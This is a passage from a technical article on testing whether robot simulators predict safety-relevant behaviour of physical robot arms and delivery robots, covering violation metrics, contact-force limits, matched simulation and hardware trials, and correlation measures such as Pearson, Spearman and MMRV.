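# Testing whether a robot simulator predicts safety-relevant behaviour

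## Simulators, physical robots and the question of prediction

A robot simulator is a computer program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move, and what the robot's cameras and other sensors would register, if the robot carried out a given series of commands. Developers use simulators to train the software that controls robots and to test it before it runs on a physical robot. A simulated test is useful only if it predicts what the physical robot will do. Prediction matters most for collisions, drops and excessive force, because discovering them on the physical robot can break objects or hurt people.

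The software under test is a policy, a program that maps the robot's state, sensor data and instructions to a set of actions (Construction Physics, *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*). It is usually a trained neural network. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. One widely used example is π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released in 2025. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) limits the term to systems that generate control commands directly, and excludes those in which a model selects from a set of ready-made skills. This difference affects testing because an engineer can check ready-made skills one by one, whereas a VLA may produce almost any motion the arm is capable of.

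### What a simulator computes

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe a simulation as a pair of approximations. Write $s_t$ for the state of the world at time step $t$ (the position and velocity of everything in it), $a_t$ for the robot's action and $z_t$ for what its sensors register. The real world has dynamics $T_r(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which give the probability of each next state, and a sensor model $O_r(z_t \mid s_t)$, which gives the probability of each reading. A simulator puts its own versions in their place, and its builders try to make

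$$T_s(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \approx T_r(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad O_s(z_t \mid s_t) \approx O_r(z_t \mid s_t).$$

Suppose a robot arm is clearing a table and its gripper is closing on a glass. The policy receives the latest camera image, the joint positions and the instruction, and outputs an action, such as a target angle for each joint. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025), which documents a simulation framework of that name, lists what happens next. The simulator first trims or rescales the action, then runs one or more short physics steps. In each step, a motor model converts the command into forces at the joints and the physics engine moves the scene forward. At set intervals, a renderer draws the scene from the camera's position. Finally, the simulator checks whether the run is over and assembles the observations for the policy's next input.

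MuJoCo's *Simulation*, the documentation of a common physics engine, describes the physics step in two parts. The engine computes the acceleration of every body from the current state and the control signal, which includes working out which bodies touch and what forces act between them. A numerical integrator then advances the state by one timestep. The simulated glass therefore moves in jumps small enough to look continuous, and the engine's contact model determines the force on it. A developer who claims that the gripper never squeezes too hard relies on that computed force as evidence.

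A rollout is one complete run of a policy on one task, simulated or physical. The rule for ending it is part of the test. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of household tasks for measuring the safety of robot arms, ends a simulated rollout once the goal condition has held for ten consecutive steps or the time limit has passed. A physical rollout follows the same loop of observation and action, with real motors, objects and cameras in place of simulated ones. For *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) wrote software in which changing one line sent a policy's actions to a small wheeled robot instead of the Habitat simulator.

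### Why developers simulate

Physical rollouts require a robot, a room and usually a person to put the objects back in place each time. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) calls reliable physical evaluation expensive, slow and hard to scale, and the study itself used far fewer physical rollouts (1,115) than simulated ones (11,800).

The difference in speed can be far larger than that ratio. *Isaac Lab* reports over 1.6 million simulation steps a second for an arm that opens a drawer, with thousands of copies of the scene running in parallel on eight graphics processors. If each step represented a fiftieth of a second (an assumed figure), one second of computing would cover almost nine hours of robot time. This case is favourable because the policy does not use camera images. With cameras, rendering typically takes up most of the computing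 time, and a large VLA also needs time to compute each action.

Simulation also makes tests repeatable. MuJoCo is deterministic, so the same starting state and controls produce the same motion. A developer can replay a failure step by step, or move the glass two centimetres, keep everything else the same and attribute any change in the outcome to the move. Tests on physical robots can't be repeated this exactly, because friction, lighting and the position of the glass vary a little from run to run. Whole simulated test systems are somewhat less repeatable than their physics engines. Peng and colleagues fixed the starting states of their scenes and still found some randomness from rendering.

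Simulation also avoids injuries. High-speed collisions, hardware faults and people who move unpredictably are difficult to stage with a physical robot and dangerous when staged. Peng and colleagues add that physical damage is costly and hard to reverse, so developers cannot learn safe behaviour mainly from large numbers of real accidents. This is a strong reason to simulate, but the behaviours for which simulation is most attractive also have the fewest physical observations to check the simulator against.

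### Transfer, realism and prediction

The subject here is whether test results in a simulator predict test results on the physical robot. This is easy to confuse with whether a policy trained in the simulator works on the robot, or whether the simulator looks and behaves realistically.

Training a policy in a simulator is a separate matter from predicting its behaviour, because a policy trained in a poor simulator can still succeed on hardware. Developers often vary friction, mass and lighting at random during training so that the policy copes with a range of conditions wide enough to include the real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues note that transfer can succeed without an exact copy of reality if the policy is robust to the differences. Such a policy may clear tables well even if the simulator's estimate of how often it drops a glass is wrong by a factor of five. Prediction still matters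 when a policy does not have to transfer from simulation. For example, *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark, includes a test of a policy that had learned from no simulated data.

In 2020, Kadian and colleagues distinguished a simulator's realism from its predictivity, which relates test results in simulation to test results on the robot. They argued that researchers should judge a simulator primarily by its predictivity, meaning how likely method A is to beat method B on the robot if it does so in simulation. Six years later, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* still treats the matter as unresolved, and warns that neither realistic visuals nor a large number of tasks guarantees that conclusions from simulation will hold on the robot. Many builders of simulated tests copy real scenes as closely as they can, and *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026)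 says this fidelity "purportedly" makes the results transfer.

Realism is still useful. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, argue for near-photographic images in tests of policies that depend on cameras, since a policy's behaviour presumably depends on the quality of its input. But realism in one respect is little evidence of realism in another. A perfect image of a wet glass does not show how slippery the glass is, and a plain grey cylinder with the right friction might predict drops better.

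The sim-to-real gap is any difference between what happens in the simulator and what happens on the robot under the same conditions (contact, friction and sensor delay are frequent causes). For the part of it that concerns test results, Aljalbout and colleagues give a formula. Let $J_s(\pi)$ and $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected score of policy $\pi$ in simulation and in reality. The performance gap is then

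$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_s(\pi) - J_r(\pi)|.$$

The score usually measures progress on the task, but the same comparison works for safety. A violation is any breach of a stated safety requirement during a rollout, whether or not the robot completes the task. Let $V_s(\pi)$ and $V_r(\pi)$ be the probabilities that a simulated and a physical rollout, respectively, contain at least one violation. The relevant measure is the signed difference $V_s(\pi) - V_r(\pi)$, because the direction of the error matters. Overstating collisions wastes users' time, but understating them can lead users to put an unsafe robot among people.

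Measuring this difference requires the same conditions in simulation and in reality, so developers build digital twins, simulated copies of one particular physical setup. (Some engineers reserve the term for copies continually updated with live sensor data.) Kadian and colleagues made a 3D scan of a laboratory with its obstacles in place, loaded it into their simulator, and set the simulated robot's width, height and camera angle to those of the real one. *X2Real* copied a physical test booth by hand, including its light sources, and *PolaRiS* (2025) set up six pairs of real and simulated environments at two institutions. Rollouts of the same policy in both environments of a pair are called matched trials. The match is never perfect, and Peng and colleagues describe theirs as approximate. A looser match makes it harder to tell whether a disagreement comes from the simulator's physics or from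 a difference in setup, such as the position of a bowl.

### Success and safety in one task

Return to the robot that clears a table. Its task is to carry six dishes to a counter. Its safety requirements are to drop nothing and never to press on a person above a set force. Peng and colleagues score each rollout separately on success and on safety, which gives four outcomes. Applied to the table, they look like this:

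| | No violation | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Safe success: six dishes on the counter, nobody touched | Unsafe success: six dishes on the counter, but the arm struck a diner's wrist on the way |
| Task not completed | Safe failure: the robot cannot grip the last plate and leaves it | Unsafe failure: the robot drops a bowl on the floor and leaves the rest |

Success in this task depends on the final state, but safety depends on the whole run. A photograph of the counter at the end would show whether the robot succeeded, but not the blow to the wrist. Some requirements concern only the order of events. One group of tasks in Peng and colleagues' benchmark requires the robot to put the lid on a container before carrying it, and the final scene can be identical whether or not the robot followed that order. Their software therefore checks the requirements at every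 step and lets the rollout continue after a violation, so that the robot can still complete the task or fail at it.

The success rate is the sum of the top row of the table. The violation rate, the share of rollouts with at least one violation, is the sum of the right-hand column. The two sums share only one cell, so a simulator can predict one rate well and the other badly.

Yang and colleagues consider a bare success rate too coarse, so they list a failed grasp and an object dropped after a good grasp as different failures. Both leave the table uncleared, but dropping a glass can also break it. A robot that never moves would have a perfect safety record without doing any of the task, so testers also record engagement, meaning whether the robot touched the task objects at all.

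"Success" can mean different things in a simulator and on a real robot. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulated insertion that counts as complete because the part reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. In the kitchen, a simulator might count a plate as delivered once its centre is over the counter, although a real plate released there would rock on the edge.

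### How a simulated result enters a safety case

Developers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have long used safety cases to explain why a system can be trusted. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context. Some risk may remain, and the argument applies only to the stated use. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for making such arguments about AI.

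For the table-clearing robot, the top claim might be that the arm is acceptably safe in a particular canteen. Under it stand narrower claims, and one of them is that the arm does not strike a person above the force limit (a limit that may come from a technical standard). Suppose the developer runs 10,000 simulated rollouts in which simulated diners reach across the table, records the highest contact force in each, and finds none over the limit. Strictly, this is a finding about the simulator. Three further statements have to be true before it supports the claim about the canteen:

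- The simulated diners and tables resemble those in the canteen, including the awkward cases.
- The force that the simulator reports is the same physical quantity that the limit restricts, measured over the same area and length of time.
- Contact forces on the physical arm do not exceed the simulated ones by more than a stated allowance.

The third claim is about prediction, and it needs its own evidence. Showing that the simulator predicts how often the robot clears the table supports a claim about usefulness, but adds no support for the claim about force.

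### The question and the evidence for it

For a given robot, policy and set of conditions, how closely do the frequency and severity of a specified unsafe behaviour in the simulator predict those on the physical robot? Is the prediction accurate enough to support the claim that relies on it? The answers can differ between behaviours. A simulator could predict collisions with a table edge well, because they depend mostly on geometry, but predict slipping glasses poorly, because they depend on friction.

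Matched trials are the most direct evidence of whether a simulator predicts a robot's behaviour. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) states that, for a simulator to stand in for physical tests, performance in simulation and on the physical robot must at least rise and fall together when the initial conditions are identical. A safety case generally needs more, because its claims are about how often and how hard a robot hits people, not about which of two robots hits them less.

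Other comparisons help to explain a disagreement. *Physical AI* recommends sending the same series of commands to the simulated and the physical robot and comparing the responses. The policy is not involved, so a difference in motion points to the physics. But good agreement on replayed commands does not show that a full rollout will agree, because errors of any kind grow once the policy is back and reacts to the robot's slightly wrong position. Yang and colleagues suggest statistical measures of the distance between whole simulated and physical trajectories. Developers can also look for failures in simulation and then try to reproduce them on hardware, or count violations in physical trials alone.

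All of these use few physical runs. *PolaRiS* uses 20 physical rollouts per policy in each environment, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* uses five for each combination of policy, task and type of disturbance. That can be enough to rank policies by success. But if a robot drops a glass in one rollout out of 20 on average, and the rollouts are independent, there is about a 77% chance of seeing no drops in five rollouts and about a 36% chance of seeing none in 20.

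## Measuring the same safety behaviour in simulation and on hardware

Violation rates from simulation and hardware are comparable only if "violation" means the same thing in both. Testers can read every position, speed and contact force in the scene from a simulator, but in a physical test they have only cameras, joint sensors, perhaps a load cell, and a person watching. They therefore have to define a violation by a quantity they can obtain in both settings.

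### From a hazard to a verdict

For the table-clearing robot, one hazard is that the arm traps a diner's hand against the table. The matching requirement is that the arm never presses on a hand with more than a set force. The measured quantity is the contact force $F_t$ at each moment $t$ of the rollout, and the threshold is a limit $F_{\max}$. The verdict on the rollout is

$$v = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_t F_t > F_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

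and the average of $v$ over many rollouts estimates the violation rate, $V_s$ in simulation or $V_r$ on the robot.

Testers should store the maximum force as well as the verdict. If the limit is 140 newtons (N), a run that peaks at 5 N and one that peaks at 139 N both pass, though the second is nearly a violation. Results from *Alpha* (Joy, 2026), a simulated test bench for robot arms directed by a language model, show that a yes-or-no score can also omit differences between failures. One injected fault moved the arm's targets out of reach, and every run failed at all three strengths of the fault. But the final placement error of a simple scripted planner, run for comparison, grew from 18 to 28 centimetres as the fault got stronger.

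The same method applies to other hazards. The clearance and stopping-distance thresholds in this table are invented, but the spill threshold comes from Peng and colleagues.

| Hazard | Measured quantity | Threshold | In the simulator | On hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm swings past a diner's face | Clearance: smallest distance between arm and person | 10 cm | Distance between the two 3D models | Motion-capture markers or depth cameras |
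| The arm traps a hand | Contact force | 140 N | Force from the physics engine | Load cell in a dummy hand |
| The robot spills hot soup | Share of the liquid that leaves the bowl | 15% | Count of liquid particles outside the bowl | Weight of the bowl before and after |
| The arm stops too late | Stopping distance: travel between the stop signal and standstill | 20 cm | Logged positions | Joint sensors |

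Each row still leaves room for the two sides to drift apart. Take stopping distance. An arm that moves at speed $v$, reacts after a delay $t_d$ and then brakes with deceleration $a$ travels

$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A robot moving at 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, travels 10 centimetres before the brakes engage and another 10 centimetres while braking. A simulator that leaves out the delay gives half the true stopping distance, and so does a physical test in which the tester starts measuring when the brakes engage.

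Everyday words such as "dropped" can also be defined differently in simulation and on hardware. In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, an object counts as toppled when it tilts past a set angle, which is 45° for most tableware and 15° for containers of liquid. An object counts as dropped once it is within about five centimetres of the floor, so a cup that slips out of the gripper and lands upright on the table is not a drop, although a person scoring the physical run might record it as one. Either definition of a drop is defensible, but if the simulator uses one and the laboratory uses the other, the comparison measures the difference between the definitions as well as the sim-to-real gap.

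### Force limits for contact with people

Developers can take the threshold for contact with people from existing standards. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, name ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 as the standards that define the core safeguards, including those for speed, force and distance from people. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, lists force limits by body region. For the hand and fingers, it allows 140 N when the hand is trapped and 280 N for a brief blow when the hand can recoil. For the face, the limit for a steady force is 65 N. The specification also limits pressure, because the same force hurts more through a sharp edge. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated the specification's material on human contact, so a safety case should name the edition its limit comes from.

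The limit is twice as high when the hand is free to move, so the same contact can pass or fail depending on whether something behind the hand traps it. A simulation in which the hand floats in the air can't test the trapped case.

The force reading also depends on the time over which the force is measured, so the same blow can give different readings without being any more or less dangerous. Suppose the arm strikes a hand and transfers an impulse (force multiplied by time) of 2 newton-seconds. If the physics engine resolves the whole blow in one step of 1/240 of a second, the force is 480 N, well over the limit for a brief blow. With a step of 1/120 of a second, it is 240 N, which is within the limit. On hardware, a soft pad in front of the load cell might spread the blow over 20 milliseconds, giving an average reading of 100 N.

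A sensible remedy is to simulate the measuring instrument too. The developer models the dummy hand, with its pad and load cell, places it in the simulated scene, and applies the same filter to the simulated and physical force signals before comparing them with the limit. The developer is then comparing simulated and physical readings from the same device. How well that device represents a real hand is a separate question that applies equally to both readings.

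### Monitors that check a rule at every step

A single maximum can't express a requirement about the order of events. Peng and colleagues write their requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold at which times. In one of their tasks, the robot has to close a hinged jar before carrying it to another place. The rule is

$$\big(\text{on}(\textit{jar}, \textit{table}) \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{closed}(\textit{jar})\big) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\text{intact}(\textit{jar}).$$

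$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", and "intact" means neither dropped nor tilted by more than 30°. $\mathbf{W}$ means "weak until", so the jar must stay on the table unless and until it is closed. Each term is measured directly from the simulated scene, such as the hinge angle, without a language model or other learned judge.

Before the rollout starts, software turns the rule into a small machine with a few states. At every step the machine reads the measurements and moves to its next state. For the first half of the jar rule it looks like this:

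| Current state | Jar closed | Jar open, on the table | Jar open, off the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Released | Waiting | Violated |
| Released | Released | Released | Released |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

If the robot lifts the open jar at step 400, the state becomes "violated" and stays that way, even if the robot then puts the jar back and closes it. Developers can then see which rule the robot broke and when.

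Writing the machine out also shows that the ordering condition stops applying once the jar has been closed for a single step. If the lid then springs open while the robot carries the jar, the run breaks no rule unless the jar also tips or falls. A stricter version, $\mathbf{G}\,(\text{on}(\textit{jar}, \textit{table}) \vee \text{closed}(\textit{jar}))$, requires that at every step the jar is on the table or closed. Both are reasonable readings of "close the jar before you carry it", and a person who scores physical runs from that sentence could apply either.

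Monitors that count events also need a rule for when one event ends. Joy's monitor checks contacts 240 times a second, so a contact that lasts half a second triggers it 120 times. Joy merges these detections into one incident, which ends only after 15 steps (about 0.06 seconds) without a violation. In the worst condition, 124 raw detections became two incidents. The counts were the same for any window from 1 to 60 steps, because those violations continued unbroken for hundreds of steps. The count for a bouncing cup would depend more on the window. "Collisions per hour" also depends on this rule, but the violation rate does not, because it counts rollouts with at least one violation.

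### Why a raw safety rate rewards inaction

Since an idle robot breaks no rules, a low violation rate can mean that a policy is careful or that it does nothing. (The weak until makes sure of this for the jar: under the ordinary "until", a robot that leaves it alone would be in violation for never closing it.)

Peng and colleagues separate the two by engagement, which they date from the arm's first touch of a task object. They count only violations from that moment on, which makes the violation rate an exact product:

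$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{engaged}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged}).$$

The researchers tested three policies in simulation, first as released and then after fine-tuning (further training) on safe, successful demonstrations of the task.

| Policy | Engagement | Violations once engaged | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, as released | 41.3% | 54.0% | 22.3% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 83.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% |
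| π0, as released | 56.3% | 29.6% | 16.7% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 95.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| SmolVLA, as released | 33.0% | 51.2% | 16.8% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 88.7% | 42.1% | 37.3% |

For π0.5, engagement doubled and the violation rate among engaged rollouts fell by more than half, so the overall violation rate dropped slightly. For π0 and SmolVLA, the overall rate rose, although both policies had become safer once engaged. As released, these policies almost never completed a task, and much of their apparent safety came from rollouts in which the arm touched nothing.

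The right figure for a safety case depends on what the case claims. The plain violation rate measures how often the people around the table are exposed to a violation, and a canteen that switched to the fine-tuned SmolVLA would see more than twice as many violations per rollout. But nobody will keep using a robot that ignores the dishes, so engagement in service will be close to 100%, and the plain violation rate will be close to the rate once engaged.

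A simulator can match the overall violation rate on hardware by accident, because that rate is the product of how often the policy engages and how often it violates when it does, and errors in the two can cancel. Suppose a policy engages in half of its simulated rollouts and violates in 40% of those, while on hardware it always engages and violates in 20% of rollouts. Both overall rates are 20%, but the match is unlikely to hold for the next policy. Testers therefore need to record engagement both in simulation and on hardware, which is easy to do from video or joint data.

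The definition of engagement needs adjusting for hazards to people. Peng and colleagues count a rollout as safe if the first violation comes before the arm has touched a task object. They did this to avoid blaming a policy for a badly placed scene, and the case never arose in their experiments. In the canteen, however, a rollout would count as safe even if the arm hit a diner on its way to the first plate. For human contact, engagement should begin when the arm leaves its resting position.

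Wheeled robots show the same effect. In *CostNav*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) simulated food deliveries by a pavement robot under seven navigation methods, with 100 deliveries each. They estimated the cost of injuries to pedestrians by taking the change in speed at impact, looking up the probability of each level of injury in car-crash data, and adjusting for the robot's lower weight. A policy called NavDP had the lowest injury cost, at $9.30 per delivery, but it moved at an average of 7 centimetres per second and ran out of time in 91% of its deliveries. CANVAS, the policy that delivered most reliably, had an injury cost of $14.38 per delivery. But NavDP covered only 11 metres per delivery and CANVAS covered 90, so the injury cost per kilometre was about $850 for NavDP and $160 for CANVAS. Distance is a much better denominator than the number of attempts, though it isn't a perfect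 measure of exposure, since a pedestrian can walk into a robot that is standing still.

### How the simulator mismeasures

Physics engines often compute contact on simplified shapes because using an object's exact surface takes too long. In MuJoCo, these shapes can extend beyond the visible surface, so the engine records contact between objects that are visibly apart. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) measured how much this distorts collision counts for π0.5 alone and for π0.5 with a safety filter, software that alters the arm's motion to keep it clear of obstacles. They dismissed a recorded collision as an artefact unless the visible surfaces overlapped or the obstacle had moved. By this test, 89% of the recorded collisions were real for π0.5 alone, but only 41% were real with the filter.

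The raw count overstates collisions by about 12% for π0.5 alone and by about 140% for the filtered version, probably because the filter guides the arm close to obstacles, through the space between the visible surface and the invisible one. The error is hard to correct because it varies between policies. A developer who measured it on one policy and applied the same factor to another could be wrong by more than a factor of two, and would be most wrong about the more careful policy.

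Wilkinson and colleagues report that their main comparisons between controllers came out the same under an older criterion, which counts a collision when an obstacle moves by more than a millimetre. The filtered policy was much safer whichever definition was used. But a claim about how often an arm hits something depends on the collision rate itself, which can change with the definition. The check also removes only contacts that were false within the simulation. Finding out whether the remaining contacts would happen on a real table requires hardware tests, and Wilkinson and colleagues gave hardware demonstrations but did not measure a collision rate in them.

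Simulated forces can be less accurate than simulated contacts. Joy's monitor records a "violent collision" when the force between the arm and an object it is not holding exceeds 3,000 N. Joy set the threshold that high because ordinary grasps in the simulator already produce 2,000 to 2,600 N. That is about the weight of 200 to 265 kilograms, far more than any real tabletop gripper exerts. The threshold makes sense for avoiding false alarms within one simulator, but it is more than 20 times the 140 N limit for a trapped hand, so the absence of recorded collisions can't support any claim about people. Lowering the threshold to 140 N would not help much, because an engine that gives 2,000 N for a normal grasp is unlikely to give the right force for a bump against a wrist.

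If developers adjust a threshold until the simulated results look plausible, then adjust it again after seeing the physical results, the two sets of results will agree because of those adjustments. Testers should base the threshold on the hazard and fix it in writing before the first physical rollout.

### How the physical test mismeasures

The usual problem on hardware is missing data. The arm has no skin that registers every touch, so a person has to judge from video or memory whether it touched anything. Peng and colleagues' monitor needs the simulator's internal data, so the operator judged their physical rollouts.

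Wang and colleagues tested how well an expert and three AI models could recognise collisions from camera images. They simulated a robot sharing a home with a person and used the simulator's contact record as the correct answer. The expert and the models looked at images from three moments of each clip and judged whether the robot was safe, had hit the surroundings or had hit the person. A second task was to warn of collisions about to happen. On a score that averages performance over the three classes, no model got above 56% on either task, and the expert reached 74%. Contact with furniture and walls was the hardest to see. With only the cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, the expert scored about 34% on this class, because neither camera showed the robot's whole body and light contact left no visible trace.

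An operator standing beside the robot sees and hears more than three moments from two cameras, so these figures are probably too pessimistic for a laboratory. They still suggest that missed touches lower the violation rate measured on the physical robot, which makes a simulator that counts every touch look too pessimistic when it may be right.

Operators also affect the measurements when they intervene. If someone presses the emergency stop during a collision, the highest force recorded before the stop is only a lower bound on the force the robot would have reached, whereas the simulated collision runs to its end. A simple remedy is to log every stop as a separate outcome and end the simulated rollout by the same rule, for instance as soon as the force passes a stated value. Severity can then be compared up to the stop, but not beyond it.

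Kim and colleagues are unusual in reporting the severity of collisions on both sides. After the simulated deliveries they ran the same trained CANVAS policy on a physical robot for eight deliveries. The share of deliveries that arrived on time and intact was similar, at 70% in simulation and 62.5% on the pavement. The two measures of severity, however, point in opposite directions:

| | Simulation | Physical robot |
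|---|---|---|
| Average collision impulse | 149 newton-seconds | 67 newton-seconds |
| Average change in speed | 0.41 metres per second | 1.33 metres per second |

The simulated collisions had more than twice the impulse of the physical ones, but the physical collisions had more than three times the change in speed. For a robot that moves freely, impulse equals mass times change in speed, so dividing the average impulse by the average change in speed should give roughly the robot's mass. The result is 364 kilograms in simulation and almost exactly 50 on the pavement. A ratio of averages is only a rough guide, but this gap is too large to ignore. Perhaps the simulated impulse adds up over long contacts, as when a robot keeps pushing against a wall. The physical impulse seems to be just the change in speed multiplied by an assumed mass, because the ratio is so close to a round number. In either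 case, the two columns probably report different quantities under the same labels.

The robots also hit different things. The physical robot hit plants and a fence, and the simulated results have no entry for either. The simulated robot sometimes hit pedestrians, but the physical one hit none in its eight deliveries. The pedestrian-injury costs, $14.38 in simulation and $0 on hardware, are therefore very weak evidence of whether the simulator is right about pedestrians.

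### Building matched trials

Even with a shared definition, a difference between the two rates could come from the setup, so matched trials also need matching setups. The first thing to match is the scene: the shape, mass and position of every object, the camera positions and the robot's starting pose. Peng and colleagues chose one simulated scene for each of two tasks, rebuilt it on a real table and made the same kinds of change to both versions, recolouring the target object in some rollouts and moving the objects in others. Objects on a real table never end up exactly where the simulation file puts them. Testers can measure the objects' positions after each reset, so that they know the mismatch, and run the simulation from those positions.

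The simulation and the hardware must run the same policy program, which includes the image size, camera views, control rate and handling of outputs as well as the trained network. All of these affect behaviour. In Peng and colleagues' simulated tests, each policy outputs a batch of actions, and the arm carries out the first eight before the policy looks at the scene again. Carrying out sixteen on hardware would double the time before the robot could notice a slipping cup. Kim and colleagues used one trained policy throughout, but the simulated robot relied on a camera and satellite positioning, while the physical one found its position with a laser scanner. That difference may have been harmless, but a developer could learn little about the simulator from a collision caused by a wrong position.

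Tests need repeated runs both in simulation and on hardware. Peng and colleagues started two simulated runs from the same state with the same random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), and 39% of the pixels in the first overview image still differed because of the renderer. Both runs succeeded, but they took different numbers of steps. Physical runs still vary more, because changing the seed in a fixed simulated scene changes little except the policy's own random choices. Simulated results will therefore usually look more consistent than they should. Randomly shifting the simulated objects by as much as the measured reset error makes the variation in simulation closer to that on hardware. Running the policies in random order on hardware also helps, because otherwise gripper pad wear during the week counts against whichever policy is tested last.

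Agreement between simulation and hardware is weak evidence when there are few repeats. Five good deliveries out of eight are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 86%. Kim and colleagues conclude from the match with the simulator's 70% that its physics is adequate to reproduce performance on the robot. Eight deliveries are too few to support that conclusion, because many quite poor simulators would have passed the same test.

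Testers also have to choose the unit for which they pair a simulated rate with a physical one. The coarsest unit is the policy, which gives a laboratory with three policies three points to compare. A finer unit is the cell, one combination of policy, task and condition. Peng and colleagues had three policies, two tasks and two conditions (unchanged and changed), which makes twelve cells, with 30 rollouts per cell in simulation and 30 on hardware.

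The most detailed comparison pairs individual rollouts by starting position. Suppose a tester uses 30 starting positions and finds six violations in simulation and six on hardware. If they occur at the same six positions, the simulator has correctly predicted which ones are dangerous. If they occur at twelve different positions, the rates still agree at 20%, but there are six missed failures (safe in simulation, unsafe on hardware) and six false alarms (the reverse). A developer who wants to find dangerous table layouts in simulation needs the first result, but can't tell it from the second using the rates alone.

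Pairing single rollouts works best when the start largely determines the outcome. This is easy to arrange between two simulations because they can share a random seed. Joy ran a language-model planner and a scripted planner with the same seeds, and in all 60 pairs that did not involve corrupted planner output, either both succeeded or both failed. The gripper slipped in the same runs for both planners because the seed determined whether it slipped. A physical robot has no such seed. If a policy commits a violation with probability $p$ from a given start, two independent rollouts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 42% for $p = 0.3$, even if the simulator is perfect. Testers can estimate this rate by pairing the simulator with itself, and only disagreement above it is evidence against the simulator.

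The person who judges the physical rollouts should not know which policy was running or what the simulator predicted, since expectations can easily sway the judgement of a doubtful touch. Simulated rollouts can be used to check a human judge, because they come with both a video and the monitor's verdict. The same person can score a sample of simulated videos with the verdicts hidden, much as Wang and colleagues' expert did. The share of violations that the person misses in these videos gives a rough idea of how many are missing from the physical count, though a real knocked glass may be easier to spot than a rendered one.

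Finally, the conditions have to be hard enough for violations to occur. In Peng and colleagues' Clutter tasks, the arm removes an object from among crowded tableware. Seven policies, counting released and fine-tuned versions separately, ran 5,775 simulated rollouts of these tasks in total without a violation, although the physical arm did break the rule in matching scenes. Lenient thresholds for tilting and dropping may be part of the reason. When every policy has a simulated violation rate of zero, we can't tell whether the simulator distinguishes a careful policy from a clumsy one.

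Conditions that sound difficult may be harmless. Joy set a sensor delay at three levels of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulator stored only half a second of history, so all three levels produced the same half-second delay. The resulting error of 2.5 centimetres fitted within the gripper's opening, and all 30 runs succeeded. A small pilot in simulation and on hardware would reveal harmless conditions before the main trials and confirm that each condition takes effect as intended.

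When testers make violations likely on hardware, they need stand-ins, such as plastic cups for glasses, water for soup and a dummy hand for a diner's. The simulated scene has to include the same stand-ins, each with its own weight and surface, because a plastic cup tips more easily than a glass. Violation rates in these trials are higher than would occur in the canteen, since the testers chose conditions that make violations likely. The rates can be used to compare the simulator with the robot under those conditions, but a developer who wants the rate in service has to weight them by how often each condition occurs there.

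## Correlation, ranking and error measures

After matched trials, each policy has two violation rates, one from simulation and one from hardware. A correlation shows whether the two rates rise and fall together across policies. A ranking measure shows whether simulation and hardware put the policies in the same order, and an error measure shows how far apart the rates are. Safety claims usually depend on how large a rate is, but most published comparisons report correlation or ranking.

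### Four measures on one example

Suppose four table-clearing policies drop something in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of physical rollouts, and three invented simulators try to predict those rates.

| Policy | Robot | "Uneven" simulator | "Halving" simulator | "Reversed" simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| D | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

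Write $x_i$ for the simulated rate of policy $i$, $y_i$ for its physical rate, $n$ for the number of policies, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the averages. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

Pearson's correlation coefficient equals 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept, so it is unaffected by the level and scale of the simulated rates.

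Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, applies the same formula to ranks instead of rates. If no two policies tie and $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks, the formula simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the coefficient by the same amount whether their real rates differ by one percentage point or by thirty.

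Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to deal with this:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j \; |y_i - y_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(x_i < x_j) \neq (y_i < y_j)\big].$$

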